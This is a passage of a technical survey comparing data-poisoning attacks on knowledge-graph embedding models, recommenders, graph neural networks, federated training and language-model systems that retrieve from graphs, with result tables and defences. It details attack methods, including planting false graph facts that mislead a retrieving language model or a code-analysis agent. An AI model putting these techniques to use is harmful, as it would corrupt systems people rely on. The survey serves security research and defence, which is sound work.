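A rule's confidence is the share of its predictions that are already in the graph. If a rule predicts 40 pairs of colleagues and 30 of them are in the graph, its confidence is 0.75.

Betz and colleagues use only short rules, because earlier work suggested that embedding models don't represent longer paths well. Their examples cover the three kinds:

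| Kind of rule | Example | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One fact about the same two entities | if Y is a related form of X, then X is a related form of Y | 0.92 |
| Two facts joined by a connecting entity | if X was born in Z and Z is in Y, then X has the nationality Y | 0.76 |
| A parallel with a named entity | if milk contains X, then cheese contains X | 0.86 |

For each target, the attacker finds all the rules that predict it from stored facts, takes the one with the highest confidence and looks up the facts that satisfied it. For (Karl, works_with, Joe), these could be Karl's deposit and the record that Joe owns the account. If there are two facts, as here, the attacker picks one at random, say the deposit.

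An attacker who can delete facts removes it. For an insertion, the attacker keeps Karl and deposits and draws a random replacement for Joe's account, rejecting any entity that already has that role with that relation somewhere in the graph. Alice's account would qualify only if nobody had ever paid into it, so the replacement will often be of the wrong type. This is deliberate, since the method aims for "a senseless statement" about one of the target's entities. (*MaSS* (2023) criticises existing attacks for ignoring the meaning of the facts they generate. Its own model-independent attack injects what it calls indicative paths.)

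Learning the rules took 100 seconds per graph, and each attack then took about 0.05 seconds.

### What the corrected controls found

Betz and colleagues also found a fault in the evaluation behind the 2021 attribution figures. After an attack, the original procedure removed all non-target test facts from the filter, so correct answers that appeared only in the test set counted as rivals. In deletion experiments, it also removed the deleted facts. Applying the altered filter to a deletion experiment without retraining the model lowered the targets' MRR from 1.00 to 0.76. Also carrying out the attack lowered it to 0.62, so nearly two thirds of the apparent damage came from the change in the filter.

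Their revised protocol keeps the original filter and adds any inserted facts to it, so that an inserted fact can't count as an answer ranked above the target. They averaged five runs because repeated runs of the original code varied substantially. They also included a control that the 2021 experiments lacked, a model retrained on the unedited graph. The table gives MRR after insertion for some of the attacks.

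| Inserted fact | WN18RR: DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | FB15k-237: DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, retraining only | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.820 |
| Random neighbour | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.870 | 0.863 | 0.788 |
| Direct attack | 0.989 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.859 | 0.779 |
| Feature distance | 0.890 | 0.890 | 0.998 | 0.828 | 0.845 | 0.808 |
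| Gradient cosine | 0.894 | 0.887 | 0.927 | 0.856 | 0.853 | 0.805 |
| Rules | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.878 | 0.843 | 0.856 | 0.799 |

Retraining alone lowers MRR on FB15k-237 by 0.13 to 0.18, about two fifths to half of the fall that followed random insertions in 2021. Retraining therefore caused some of the damage, but not most of it, as had been suspected. The altered filter probably explains most of the rest. It also explains why random edits seemed to do so much more harm on FB15k-237, the denser graph. Queries there tend to have more correct answers, so removing test facts from the filter creates more false rivals.

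On FB15k-237, rule-based insertions lowered MRR by only 0.01 to 0.03 more than retraining alone did, and no attack had an effect much above 0.04. On WN18RR, rule-based insertions lowered MRR by 0.11 to 0.12 more than retraining alone. About a quarter of the DistMult rankings there fell from first place, nearly all of them to second.

Betz and colleagues use the rules themselves to explain the contrast. On FB15k-237, the most confident explanation for Miyuki Sawashiro's Japanese nationality is that she was born in Tokyo. The graph also records that she lives in Tokyo and is a Japanese voice actor, and either fact is enough for another rule to predict her nationality. When they deleted one explanation after another, they found many targets with several strong supports. On WN18RR, many targets depend on the rule that the related-form relation is symmetric, and the fact that satisfies it is the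 target reversed. This dependence is direct evidence for the leak that the deletion results suggested.

### Asking a language model

AnyBURL uses only the graph's structure, while language models can also use the entities' names and any descriptions. *Exploiting Pre-Trained Language Models for Black-Box Attack against Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that later papers call PLM-Attack. According to Li and colleagues, it turns facts into vectors with a pretrained language model (one already trained on large amounts of text), then uses random walks to add information about the graph's structure. The attacker searches the target's immediate neighbourhood for the fact with the greatest expected impact. The method resembles feature similarity, but its vectors come from a language model instead of the victim model.

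LLMAtKGE, the attack that Li and colleagues published in October 2025, puts the choice to a language model as a multiple-choice question. An entity in FB15k-237 can have far too many neighbouring facts for one prompt, so the attack begins by shortening the list:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, converts the target and its neighbouring facts into vectors. The attacker keeps the facts most similar to the target, usually between 3 and 30 of them.
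2. A second model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, reads the list and a worked example, reasons about the options and picks the fact that best supports the target.
3. For an insertion, the attacker also needs a replacement entity. The candidates lie two or three steps from the target's entities. Three measures of centrality, which estimate how well connected an entity is or how often it lies on routes between others, each supply a shortlist.
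4. Qwen3 picks the replacement, and the attacker inserts the altered copy.

Taking the top 30 entities from each centrality measure gives an average of 46 candidates for WN18RR and 58 for FB15k-237. Choosing the replacement from these candidates keeps it close to the target, whereas the 2021 copying attack searched the whole graph for the least similar entity.

The fact filter also undergoes training in which Llama learns to tell true facts from false ones. Llama receives a summary of the entities up to several steps away, starting from vectors that a TransE model learned. This training took about 3 hours for WN18RR and 8 for FB15k-237 on a machine with five graphics cards.

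### The common comparison

Li and colleagues tested all these attacks on the same two graphs, with one edit per target. The table gives MRR after insertion:

| Inserted fact | WN18RR: DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE | FB15k-237: DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Direct attack | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
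| "Influence function" | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Rules (AnyBURL) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| PLM-Attack | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| LLMAtKGE | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

On WN18RR, rules do clearly more damage than LLMAtKGE to DistMult and ComplEx, and about the same damage to ConvE and TransE. Li and colleagues describe PLM-Attack as their strongest competitor, but when inserting facts into this graph, it does less damage than rules to every model. A program that learns rules in under two minutes is therefore the better choice here, unless the attacker also wants a written explanation. None of the attacks damages TransE much more than inserting a random fact does.

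The gains on FB15k-237 are small. MRR averaged over the four models is 0.69 after random insertions, 0.68 after rule-based ones, 0.67 after PLM-Attack and 0.65 after LLMAtKGE. Most of LLMAtKGE's advantage comes from TransE, the only model on this graph for which any attack beats random insertion by more than 0.05. The results for random insertion are close to those from 2021 and mostly far below those that Betz and colleagues got with the original filter, so the 2025 experiment probably used the faulty filter too. That would also explain why random edits appeared to hurt targets that all four models had ranked first.

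The influence-function row probably reflects feature similarity rather than influence, but the original 2021 figures would also put rules ahead on WN18RR for the three multiplicative models. The table leaves out the symmetry attack, so an attacker may be able to do much better than its best result.

### How much is access to the model worth?

On these results, very little. But the reason is partly that nobody in these comparisons has used the access well.

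Deletion tests more directly how well an attack finds the important fact, because the attacker doesn't have to choose a replacement entity. In the corrected WN18RR experiments, deletions chosen by rules left MRR at 0.244 for DistMult, 0.278 for ComplEx and 0.175 for ConvE. The best white-box attack on each model left it at 0.237, 0.272 and 0.174. The two approaches are about equally good at finding the target's main support, as expected if that support is usually the target fact with its two entities swapped.

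Rules nevertheless did better at insertion, by about 0.01 for DistMult and ComplEx and 0.05 for ConvE. If both approaches pick equally important facts to copy, the advantage probably comes from the choice of replacement entity. A random entity that has never had the role may do more harm than the least similar one. Swapping the two replacement methods would be an easy way to test this.

The white-box copying attacks also never score the fact they are about to insert, which is the main thing an attacker could do with the model but not without it. CRIAGE does, but Betz and colleagues and Li and colleagues left CRIAGE out of their comparisons. The evidence therefore suggests only that access to the model adds little to an attacker's ability to find a supporting fact on WN18RR. How much the model helps in designing a false fact is still an open question.

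An outsider could also carry out much of the symmetry attack. The published versions use the attacked model's scores or vectors to choose the decoy, but anyone can pick a plausible decoy by hand and insert the reversed statement about it.

### Do poisons transfer from a substitute model?

An outsider who can read the graph can train a substitute model on it, compute influence scores for that model and insert facts chosen using those scores, hoping that they also work on the victim. This could be tested directly by choosing the facts with one model, such as DistMult, and measuring the damage to another, such as ConvE. Neither Betz and colleagues nor Li and colleagues ran that experiment with influence scores.

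Indirect evidence suggests that such poisons could transfer. The rule-based attack selects facts without using any embedding model, and on WN18RR it lowered the MRR of DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE by almost the same amount. If a target fact depends on its reverse, it seems to do so in all three models. Selecting facts with a substitute model might even work better than using the victim's own vectors. Feature distance computed on ConvE did no damage to ConvE, probably because it misses the reversed fact. An attacker who computed the same score on a DistMult substitute would find that fact immediately, a prediction that would be easy to test.

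Transfer to TransE looks less certain. LLMAtKGE's extra training uses vectors from a TransE model. An outsider could train such a model, so LLMAtKGE is already partly a substitute-model attack. Its unusually good result against TransE on FB15k-237 is consistent with the idea that poisons transfer best to a model of the same kind. But Li and colleagues found that the extra training improved the filter less for TransE than for the other models, and they suspect that language models, which are built on dot products, transfer poorly to additive models.

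### Are the explanations faithful?

Both the rules and the language model provide a reason for each choice. An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the victim's prediction. Deleting the supposed cause and retraining the victim is a partial test of this. If the target prediction weakens, the deleted fact contributed to it.

By this test, the facts that rules select on WN18RR are clearly important. Deleting them and retraining reduced MRR to 0.28 or below, while retraining alone left it at 0.98 or above. On FB15k-237, MRR was 0.78 to 0.82 after the deletions and 0.82 to 0.87 after retraining alone, so the chosen fact was usually one of several supporting the prediction.

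The rule itself is harder to defend as an explanation, because its confidence depends on the graph and could be the same whatever model the bank had trained. For example, *owns* holds in one direction only, so a rule that it is symmetric would have a confidence of zero, and AnyBURL would never offer it. But DistMult would still give (Karl, owns, account) and (account, owns, Karl) the same score. *eXpath* (2024) likewise describes rule-learning methods as limited in directly explaining the predictions of embedding models. Betz and colleagues cite earlier evidence that embedding models learn little that such rules can't express. They claim only that the models "can partly be explained" this way, which seems fair.

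The language model's explanations are less convincing. One of Li and colleagues' targets links "feverish" to the noun "pyrexia", meaning fever. The attack copies the reverse fact and replaces "pyrexia" with "unfitness", giving (unfitness, derivationally_related_form, feverish). The language model's explanation is that the adjective from "unfitness" is "unfit", so the inserted fact should confuse the embedding model. But the embedding model has no information about adjectives. It treats each entity as an arbitrary identifier, so renaming them all would not change any score. The inserted fact could work for a simpler reason, since a symmetry attack would insert exactly this fact to promote "unfitness" as a rival to "pyrexia".

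The stated reasoning also contains mistakes. In the deletion attack on the same target, Qwen3 rejects (pyrexia, hypernym, symptom) partly because it reads the relation backwards. In the published prompt's worked example, the reasoning supports deleting option 1 but the answer is given as 3, which may be a misprint. The example also describes reverse facts as good ones to delete, so when Qwen3 later picks a reverse fact, its explanation may just repeat the example. The explanations are readable, and for deletion they often point to the right fact, but a defender shouldn't take them as a description of how the victim works.

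### Attacks with no particular target

An untargeted attacker doesn't need to know the model or which facts someone will later ask it about. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, also begin by learning rules. To choose insertions, they take the lowest-confidence rules for each relation and replace one condition in each rule with another relation that often occurs with the same entities, so that the altered rule still matches something. Then they insert the facts that the altered rules predict. In one of their examples, a false fact such as (James Cameron, bornIn, USA) would encourage a model to learn the bad rule that people were born in whichever country they studied in.

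Of the seven models tested on FB15k-237 and WN18RR, most were more robust to insertions than to deletions. TransE was the exception. The paper is less clear about models that learn rules themselves. Its abstract describes NCRL, one such model, as easily affected by insertions, but its list of contributions describes rule-based methods as resilient to them. NCRL also supplies the rules for the attack, so it may be unusually easy to attack this way.

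In *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of changes made without any strategy, using five models and five graphs. Corrupting the labels that tell a model which facts are true had a strong effect, and changing the model's parameters had a moderate one. Changing the graph, the only one of the three that an outsider can do, had a low effect.

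The most recent of these attacks assumes slightly more access. Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, in *When Confidence Turns Against You*, consider an attacker who can query a prediction service and see its scores. They simulate the service with a substitute model, sort the training facts by score into ten equal groups, and corrupt a sample from one group by randomly changing an entity or relation in each fact. The sample is 2%, 4% or 6% of the training data. Each corruption replaces a true fact with a false one, so the results don't isolate the effect of insertion.

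On the three denser graphs, corrupting facts with fairly high scores, but not the highest, usually did the most harm. Memariani and colleagues suggest that the model relies on these facts and has less evidence elsewhere to make up for losing them. On the two sparser graphs, including WN18RR, corrupting lower-scoring facts often did more harm. Corrupting 6% of FB15k-237 lowered DistMult's overall MRR by 12.4% when the facts came from the most harmful group, compared with 8.2% when they were chosen at random.

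That comparison favors the attack because it sets the most damaging of ten groups, chosen after the results were known, against a single random baseline. Some of the results are also noisy. For the Keci model on FB15k-237, corrupting 2% of the facts did more damage than corrupting 4%. Paired tests over six random seeds are better evidence that the scores help, since the significant results on the denser graphs are mostly in the upper groups. A targeted attacker with the same access could learn by trial and error. Memariani and colleagues describe a 2021 attack by Banerjee and others in which a reinforcement-learning agent selects false facts by observing how the target's score changes.

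Some newer black-box work attacks language models that look up facts in a graph when they answer a question. Because these systems read the graph directly, an inserted fact can take effect without retraining. In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) insert only facts built from existing entities and relations. They ask a language model for plausible wrong answers, then add the facts needed to complete a path from the question to one of them. In over 90% of the attacked questions, the system retrieved at least one of the false facts, though the language model sometimes ignored them. The black-box claim is slightly overstated, because the attack generates its paths with a model taken from one of the four systems it tests. *KEPo* (2026) plants text that presents the false claim as the latest stage in an invented sequence of events. Both attacks make a false answer look well supported,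 and neither needs to estimate the influence of a training fact.

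## Does influence-guided insertion work on recommenders, graph neural networks and other relational predictors?

A recommender also learns from stored facts. A music shop records statements such as (Ana, rated_5, Song_A) and predicts how Ana would rate songs she hasn't heard. The usual method, matrix factorisation, learns a vector for every user and every item and predicts a rating by taking the dot product of the user's vector and the item's. This is the DistMult score for a single relation whose vector is all 1s, but training fits the predictions to the recorded ratings instead of separating stored facts from made-up ones.

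The influence mathematics therefore carries over almost unchanged, and the attacker has two advantages over Karl. Anyone can open a new account with a music shop, whereas Karl can't add a person to the bank's graph. Ratings are also easier to search than facts, because the attacker can change a rating from 3 to 3.1 during the search and round it at the end.

### How fake users promote a song

*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) describes an attack that uses fake users to push a chosen item into as many real users' top-ten lists as possible. In Karl's terms, the attack promotes Alice instead of demoting Joe.

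Each fake user gives the target item the highest rating and also rates up to 20 other items, called fillers. The fillers matter because they determine the fake user's vector. Suppose a single number represents each user's taste and another represents each song, and three real users with taste 1 have each given a song 2 stars. With a regularisation weight of 1, the song's fitted value is 6/4, or 1.5, which is also the rating predicted for anyone with taste 1. Adding a fake user with taste 1 who gives the song 5 stars raises that prediction to 11/5, or 2.2. If the fake user has taste −1 instead, the same 5-star rating lowers the prediction from 1.5 to 0.2.

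The attack has five steps:

1. Estimate how much the target's predicted ratings would change if each real user's ratings disappeared from the training data.
2. Keep the 400 users with the largest estimated effect.
3. For one fake user, adjust the ratings by gradient steps to lift the target above the items now in those 400 users' top-ten lists.
4. Choose the 20 items with the highest adjusted ratings as fillers. Discard the adjusted ratings and draw new ones at random around each item's average, so that the account looks ordinary.
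5. Add the fake user to the data and start on the next one.

Step 1 uses the influence function, including the inverse Hessian, to estimate how deleting one rating would change the target's predicted rating for each user. It then adds up the absolute values of these changes, so a user whose ratings lower the target's predicted ratings counts as much as one whose ratings raise them.

Fang and colleagues define a group's influence as the sum of its members' scores, so the best group of 400 users is the 400 with the highest scores, and their greedy procedure finds it exactly. Yet they describe the choice as NP-hard, which means that no fast exact method is known, and prove that the procedure achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. The main weakness is the sum, which ignores the possibility that two users provide the same evidence.

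A second influence calculation is hidden in step 3, though the paper doesn't call it one. To follow a gradient, the attacker must know how an item's vector $y$ would move if the fake user's rating $w$ changed. With $x_u$ for the vectors of the real users who rated the item, $z$ for the fake user's vector and $\lambda$ for the regularisation weight, the answer is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial w}=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_u x_ux_u^\top+zz^\top\Big)^{-1}z$$

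This has the same form as CRIAGE's estimate. The bracket contains the curvature of the loss for one item's vector, including the curvature that the fake rating adds, with all the other vectors held fixed. In the one-number example it gives 1/(1 + 3 + 1), so each extra star raises the song's value by 0.2. That figure is exact if the users' vectors stay fixed, because the loss is a squared error.

### What the influence scores added

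Fang and colleagues tested the attack on Amazon ratings of digital music and on Yelp reviews, with ten randomly chosen targets in each. The table gives the average percentage of real users whose top-ten list contained the target. The column headings show the number of fake users as a share of real ones. PGA and SGLD are earlier attacks that try to change predicted ratings throughout the system.

| Attack | Music, 0.3% | Music, 0.5% | Music, 3% | Yelp, 0.3% | Yelp, 0.5% | Yelp, 3% |
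|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| PGA | 1.1 | 9.5 | 36.8 | 2.2 | 16.2 | 49.2 |
| SGLD | 1.4 | 10.2 | 35.9 | 2.6 | 17.6 | 51.3 |
| Optimised for 400 random users | 1.4 | 9.4 | 35.1 | 2.6 | 16.5 | 49.2 |
| Optimised for all users | 5.0 | 13.6 | 40.2 | 6.2 | 23.0 | 53.2 |
| Optimised for the 400 most influential users | 5.4 | 15.2 | 41.7 | 6.4 | 22.6 | 54.3 |
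| All users, weighted by influence | 6.5 | 15.4 | 42.9 | 7.0 | 23.1 | 55.0 |

Most of the effect comes from the fake users' top ratings for the target, however the attacker picks the fillers. In the paper's headline result, adding 0.5% fake users put a Yelp target on 150 times as many recommendation lists. PGA, which chooses its fillers at random, put it on about 108 times as many. Yelp with 0.5% fake users is also the only one of the ten published combinations in which the influential 400 did slightly worse than all users.

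Optimising for the 400 influential users worked better than optimising for 400 random users in all ten combinations. The relative advantage was largest for the smallest attacks. On the music data, it put the target on nearly four times as many lists with 0.3% fake users, but on only about 7% more with 5%. The difference from optimising for all users was much smaller, so the influence scores are mainly useful for optimising for under 5% of the users without losing effectiveness. Using the scores to weight all users usually worked slightly better still, but took more computation. With only ten targets per dataset and no published error estimates, differences of about a point are weak evidence.

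The attack also worked when the attacker saw only some of the ratings and didn't know how many dimensions the shop's vectors had. Guessing the wrong number of dimensions made little difference. The attacker was in effect computing influence scores on a substitute model, which the black-box comparisons on knowledge graphs didn't test. This gives some reason to think the method could work on knowledge graphs too, although here the attacker knew that the shop used matrix factorisation and used it for the substitute as well.

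Some recommenders use random walks instead of trained vectors. A walker moves from a user to items that user has rated, then to other people who rated them, and so on, and the system recommends the items the user hasn't rated that the walker visits most. Fang and colleagues adapted their influence scores to these recommenders by calculating how visits to the target change when the probability of following one link changes. This calculation involves no training loss, so it needs no Hessian. Optimising an existing attack for the 400 most influential users improved it in eight of ten combinations, but by at most 1.6 percentage points.

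All these budgets are small relative to the shop's data, but they can be large relative to one item's ratings. On the music data, adding 0.5% fake users means about 44 accounts and at most 1% more ratings. An average song there has only about six ratings, and the attack gives the target 44 new ones, all at the maximum score.

### Why graph neural networks are different

A graph neural network computes Karl's vector from his neighbours' vectors each time it makes a prediction, rather than looking up a stored one. In a simple version, Karl's vector is the average of his neighbours' vectors. If his neighbours are Dana at (2, 2) and Joe's account at (1.5, 0.25), Karl is at (1.75, 1.125), and with the usual vectors for works_with and Joe, (Karl, works_with, Joe) scores 4.06. If Karl then pays money into the clean account, at (−1, 0.5), the average moves to (0.83, 0.92) and the score drops to 2.13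 without any retraining.

An edge inserted before training has a second effect, because it also changes what the network learns. The earlier influence formula covers only this kind of effect, and only for a fact that adds one term to the loss. Here, one new edge alters the loss of every training example whose computation passes through it. If $f$ and $R$ are the prediction and the average training loss on the clean graph, and $f'$ and $R'$ are the same quantities with the edge added, a first-order estimate of the change in the prediction is

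$$f'(\hat\theta)-f(\hat\theta)-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla R'(\hat\theta)$$

The first two terms are the immediate effect of inserting the edge, like that of Karl's deposit in the example. The last term is the effect of retraining. For an embedding model, the immediate effect is zero and the last term reduces to the formula for inserting a fact. A graph neural network takes more work because, to compute $\nabla R'(\hat\theta)$, the attacker has to recompute the gradients of all the examples near each candidate edge.

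A common way to attack networks on ordinary graphs is to treat the adjacency matrix, the table of 0s and 1s that records which nodes are linked, as if its entries could take any value. The attacker computes the gradient of the attack's objective with respect to every entry and adds the edge with the most promising gradient. With 3,000 nodes and one type of link, the table has 9 million entries. A knowledge graph needs a separate table for each relation:

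| Graph | Entries | Memory at four bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 18 billion | 72 GB |
| FB15k-237 | 50 billion | 199 GB |
| YAGO3-10 | 561 billion | 2.2 TB |

Bhardwaj and colleagues say this is why attacks on other graph models don't scale to large graphs with many relations. *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* also argues that such attacks can't be applied directly to knowledge graphs, because these contain different types of entity and relation.

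An attacker with one target can ignore nearly all of the table, since even FB15k-237 has only 3.4 million candidate facts on each side of the target. Influence functions also supply the missing gradients for an embedding model. Every absent fact has a weight of zero in the training loss, and its influence score measures how the target's loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The attacker can compute these scores one at a time, without holding the whole table in memory.

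*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* describes an attack on models that answer a question by moving from one entity's vector to another's with a learned operation for each relation. The attacker first finds positions for certain entity vectors that would produce the wrong answer, then scores each plausible fact about those entities by how closely it fits the new positions, and inserts the best. The attack uses neither the table nor influence scores.

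This resembles the direct attack by Zhang and colleagues, but their score also subtracts how well the fact currently fits. Without that subtraction, the search can favour a fact that fits well both before and after the move, and training on such a fact would have little effect. An influence score avoids this because a fact to which the model already assigns a high probability has a small gradient.

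An attacker may also be unable to see the network that makes the final prediction. In *VGFL-SA* (2025), several organisations each train a graph neural network on their own data and send the resulting node vectors to a central server, which combines them. The attacker doesn't know the server's parameters or gradients. The attack alters links in the organisations' graphs before training, using contrastive learning, which compares altered versions of the same data. The attack is meant to raise the system's overall error, so it wouldn't give Karl control over a particular prediction.

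### Poisoning a graph the attacker can't write to

Federated learning lets several banks train link predictors together without showing one another their customers' records. Each bank trains locally on its own knowledge graph and sends the learned vectors to a server, which combines them and sends the result back for another round. A dishonest bank can send misleading vectors, but it can't insert a fact into another bank's graph.

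*Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024) shows how to make a victim predict chosen false facts this way. The attacker first works out which relations the victim's graph contains, which the shared vectors can reveal. In TransE, for example, subtracting a subject's vector from an object's gives roughly the vector of the relation between them. The attacker then writes false facts, trains a substitute model on them locally and sends the server the vectors that model produces. Over successive rounds, the attacker keeps adjusting the substitute model and sends progressively altered updates.

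Suppose the server takes a plain average, and two honest banks send (1, 2) for Karl. A third, dishonest bank that wants the average to be (0.5, 2), the position that put Alice ahead of Joe in the first ranking example, sends (−0.5, 2). The victim's next round of training will move Karl back toward a position that fits its own facts, which is probably why a single poisoned update isn't enough.

The federated attack's reported success rate reaches 100% for TransE on WN18RR, with performance on the original task nearly unchanged. This result isn't comparable with the small falls from the copying attack, because the federated attacker takes part in every round of training and promotes false facts instead of demoting true ones. CRIAGE and the direct attack both compute a useful change to a vector and then have to find a fact that would cause it, which is the hardest part. A federated participant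 can skip that step by sending the changed vector itself, so an influence score is much less useful.

### When a language model reads the graph

When a language model looks up facts in a knowledge graph as it answers, an inserted fact changes what the system retrieves but not the model's parameters. Influence functions estimate changes in parameters, so they don't apply here unless someone later retrains the retriever or the language model on the poisoned graph.

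In their tests of such systems, Zhao and colleagues inserted at most 20 facts per question into a surrounding graph of about 4,200. On one set of questions, the hardest-hit system's F1 score, which combines the accuracy and completeness of its answers, fell from 70 to 38. Twenty random facts lowered it only to 67. The system was mostly adding false answers to the true ones. The share of its answers that were correct fell from 74% to 34%, while the share of correct answers that it found fell only from 76% to 64%. Zhao and colleagues had used this system's own model to design the false paths, which may have helped the attack. Another system lost only 7 points of F1, perhaps because a separate general-purpose language model makes the final choice among its proposed answers.

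Insertion can be even easier when an AI agent queries the graph directly. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 42-million-node graph of a company's software. In one case, the researchers added three invented functions, including one that supposedly cleaned up user input before it reached a database. The agent followed the links and concluded that the code appeared to be protected against a common attack. The request handler at the start of the invented chain wasn't in the graph beforehand either, so the agent had no true record to compare with the false one. When asked directly about the planted information, nine language models accepted it in all 269 valid trials. With open-ended questions, acceptance ranged from 3% to 55%.

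*Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) protects a graph by inserting false facts so that a stolen copy will mislead the thief. Link predictors and a language model propose plausible false additions around the smallest, or nearly the smallest, set of entities that touches every fact in the graph. The graph's owner keeps the additions that most change a language model's answers. Testing an addition takes a query instead of a training run, so the owner can measure its effect directly and has no use for an influence function. The thief's accuracy drops to about 5%, while authorised users have a secret key that removes the false facts before they reach the language model.

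### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the attacker inserts | What guides the choice | Amount inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model, copying attack on WN18RR | a false fact about existing entities | estimated effect of deleting an existing fact on the target's loss | 1 fact, when an average entity has about 4 |
| Recommender, Fang and colleagues' music data | fake users with up to 21 ratings each | estimated effect of deleting a real user's ratings on the target's predicted ratings | 44 top ratings at the 0.5% level, when an average song has about 6 |
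| Graph neural network on an ordinary graph | links between nodes | gradient of the attack's objective for each possible link | – |
| Federated embedding model | altered vectors | a substitute model trained on false facts | one participant's updates in each round |
| Question answering, Zhao and colleagues | false facts that complete a path to a wrong answer | plausibility of the wrong answer and the path | up to 20 facts, about 0.5% of those around the question |
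| AI agent, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues | invented or altered nodes and links | the answer the attacker wants | 1 or 2 changes per objective |

The strength of these attacks depends on the attacker's share of the evidence behind the particular prediction, and the share of the whole dataset is a poor guide to it. The fake users outnumber a song's real raters by about seven to one, and the agent asking about an invented function may read nothing except what the attacker wrote. By contrast, a single false fact about Karl is weighed against everything else the bank knows about him, and it affects the prediction only through training. A good estimate of influence should help most in cases like Karl's. Fang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their scores gave the largest relative advantage when the attacker had the fewest fake users.

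## Which defences work against inserted facts?

Most of the papers that introduced these attacks leave defence to later work. In their attribution paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest adversarial training, ensembles of models and robustness certificates, but test none of them. Few existing defences have been tested against an attacker who knew about them, so a defence may look effective only because nobody has tried to get around it.

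### Looking for the false fact

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used CRIAGE to find errors. They reasoned that a false fact is likely to clash with the facts around it, so the model should rely on it least. They took 100 random facts from the training data, added one false fact with the same object for each, and retrained DistMult. For each of the 100 facts, they estimated how far its score would fall without each neighbour, then flagged the neighbour with the lowest value. The table gives the percentage of false facts found.

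| How the detector picks a neighbour | Random subject and relation: first guess | First two guesses | Random subject only: first guess | First two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 19.7 | 39.4 | 19.7 | 39.4 |
| Lowest model score | 16 | 37 | 26 | 47 |
| Least influence (CRIAGE) | 42 | 62 | 55 | 76 |

Influence is better for finding false facts than the model's own score, which did worse than guessing on one of the two kinds of error. Training on the false facts had raised their scores, so a low score is a poor sign that a fact is false.

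The test was easy, though. Random guessing succeeded 19.7% of the time, so the detector typically had about five neighbours to choose from. Each neighbourhood also contained exactly one planted error, and the method always flags one fact. If a bank applied it to 10,000 neighbourhoods, of which 100 contained a false fact, then at 55% accuracy it would find 55 false facts and flag 9,945 true ones.

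The errors were random, but an attacker chooses which fact to insert. Pezeshkpour and colleagues describe the error as the fact whose removal causes the least change, but their table uses the lowest signed value. These criteria are nearly equivalent for a random error with almost no effect. A well-chosen insertion has a large effect, and removing it would raise the target's score. A defender looking for the smallest change would therefore miss it, while one looking for the lowest signed value would pick it first.

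The second defender still has to examine the right prediction. The experiment measured influence on stored facts, but Karl's target is missing from the graph. His new deposit may have no visible effect on the model's prediction of where he lives. CRIAGE also multiplies the influence by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the false fact, so the estimate shrinks as the model learns that fact. If the retrained model gives it a probability of 0.95, its estimated influence is about a twentieth of what it would be if the probability were still near zero.

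Pezeshkpour and colleagues didn't try the detector on CRIAGE's own insertions, or on an attacker who knew about it.

### Checking types, rules and confidence

A type check rejects a fact if its relation doesn't normally link entities of the types involved. It would stop many of CRIAGE's insertions, such as the one that gave a Polish district a gender. But an attacker who knows about the check can limit the search to facts that pass it. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* restricts its attacker in a similar way and still reports practical attacks, although the models it targets answer multi-step questions, unlike the link predictors discussed here.

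On WN18RR, a type check can rule out few inserted facts, because every entity is a word meaning and the related-form relation can link many kinds of word. In Karl's bank, both of his additions would pass the check, because people deposit money in accounts and accounts have owners.

Rules can catch some inserted facts that type checks miss. The copying attack keeps one entity and the relation from a true fact, so it may give somebody a second birthplace, which a rule allowing only one birthplace per person would reject. No such rule can apply to deposits, since customers may pay into any number of accounts.

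A gentler approach keeps doubtful facts but reduces their weight in training. Confidence-based methods are older than the attacks: Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising*, cite a 2018 method by Shan and others that uses confidence to choose synthetic negatives for noisy graphs. The simplest version to analyse multiplies each fact's loss by the probability $p$ that the model currently gives it. With the softmax loss, a fact's pull on its own score is normally $1-p$. If the weight stays fixed during each training step, the pull becomes $p(1-p)$:

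| Probability of the fact | Pull without weighting | Pull with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The weighting removes 99% of an absurd fact's initial pull. An attacker who knew about the weighting would look for facts with a probability near 0.5, and could still get about a quarter of the pull that an absurd fact has without the weighting. But a surprising true fact loses as much pull as an absurd one. An unexpected payment between two customers may be exactly what the bank's investigators need, and the weighting would make the model slow to learn it.

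### Attacks designed to look ordinary

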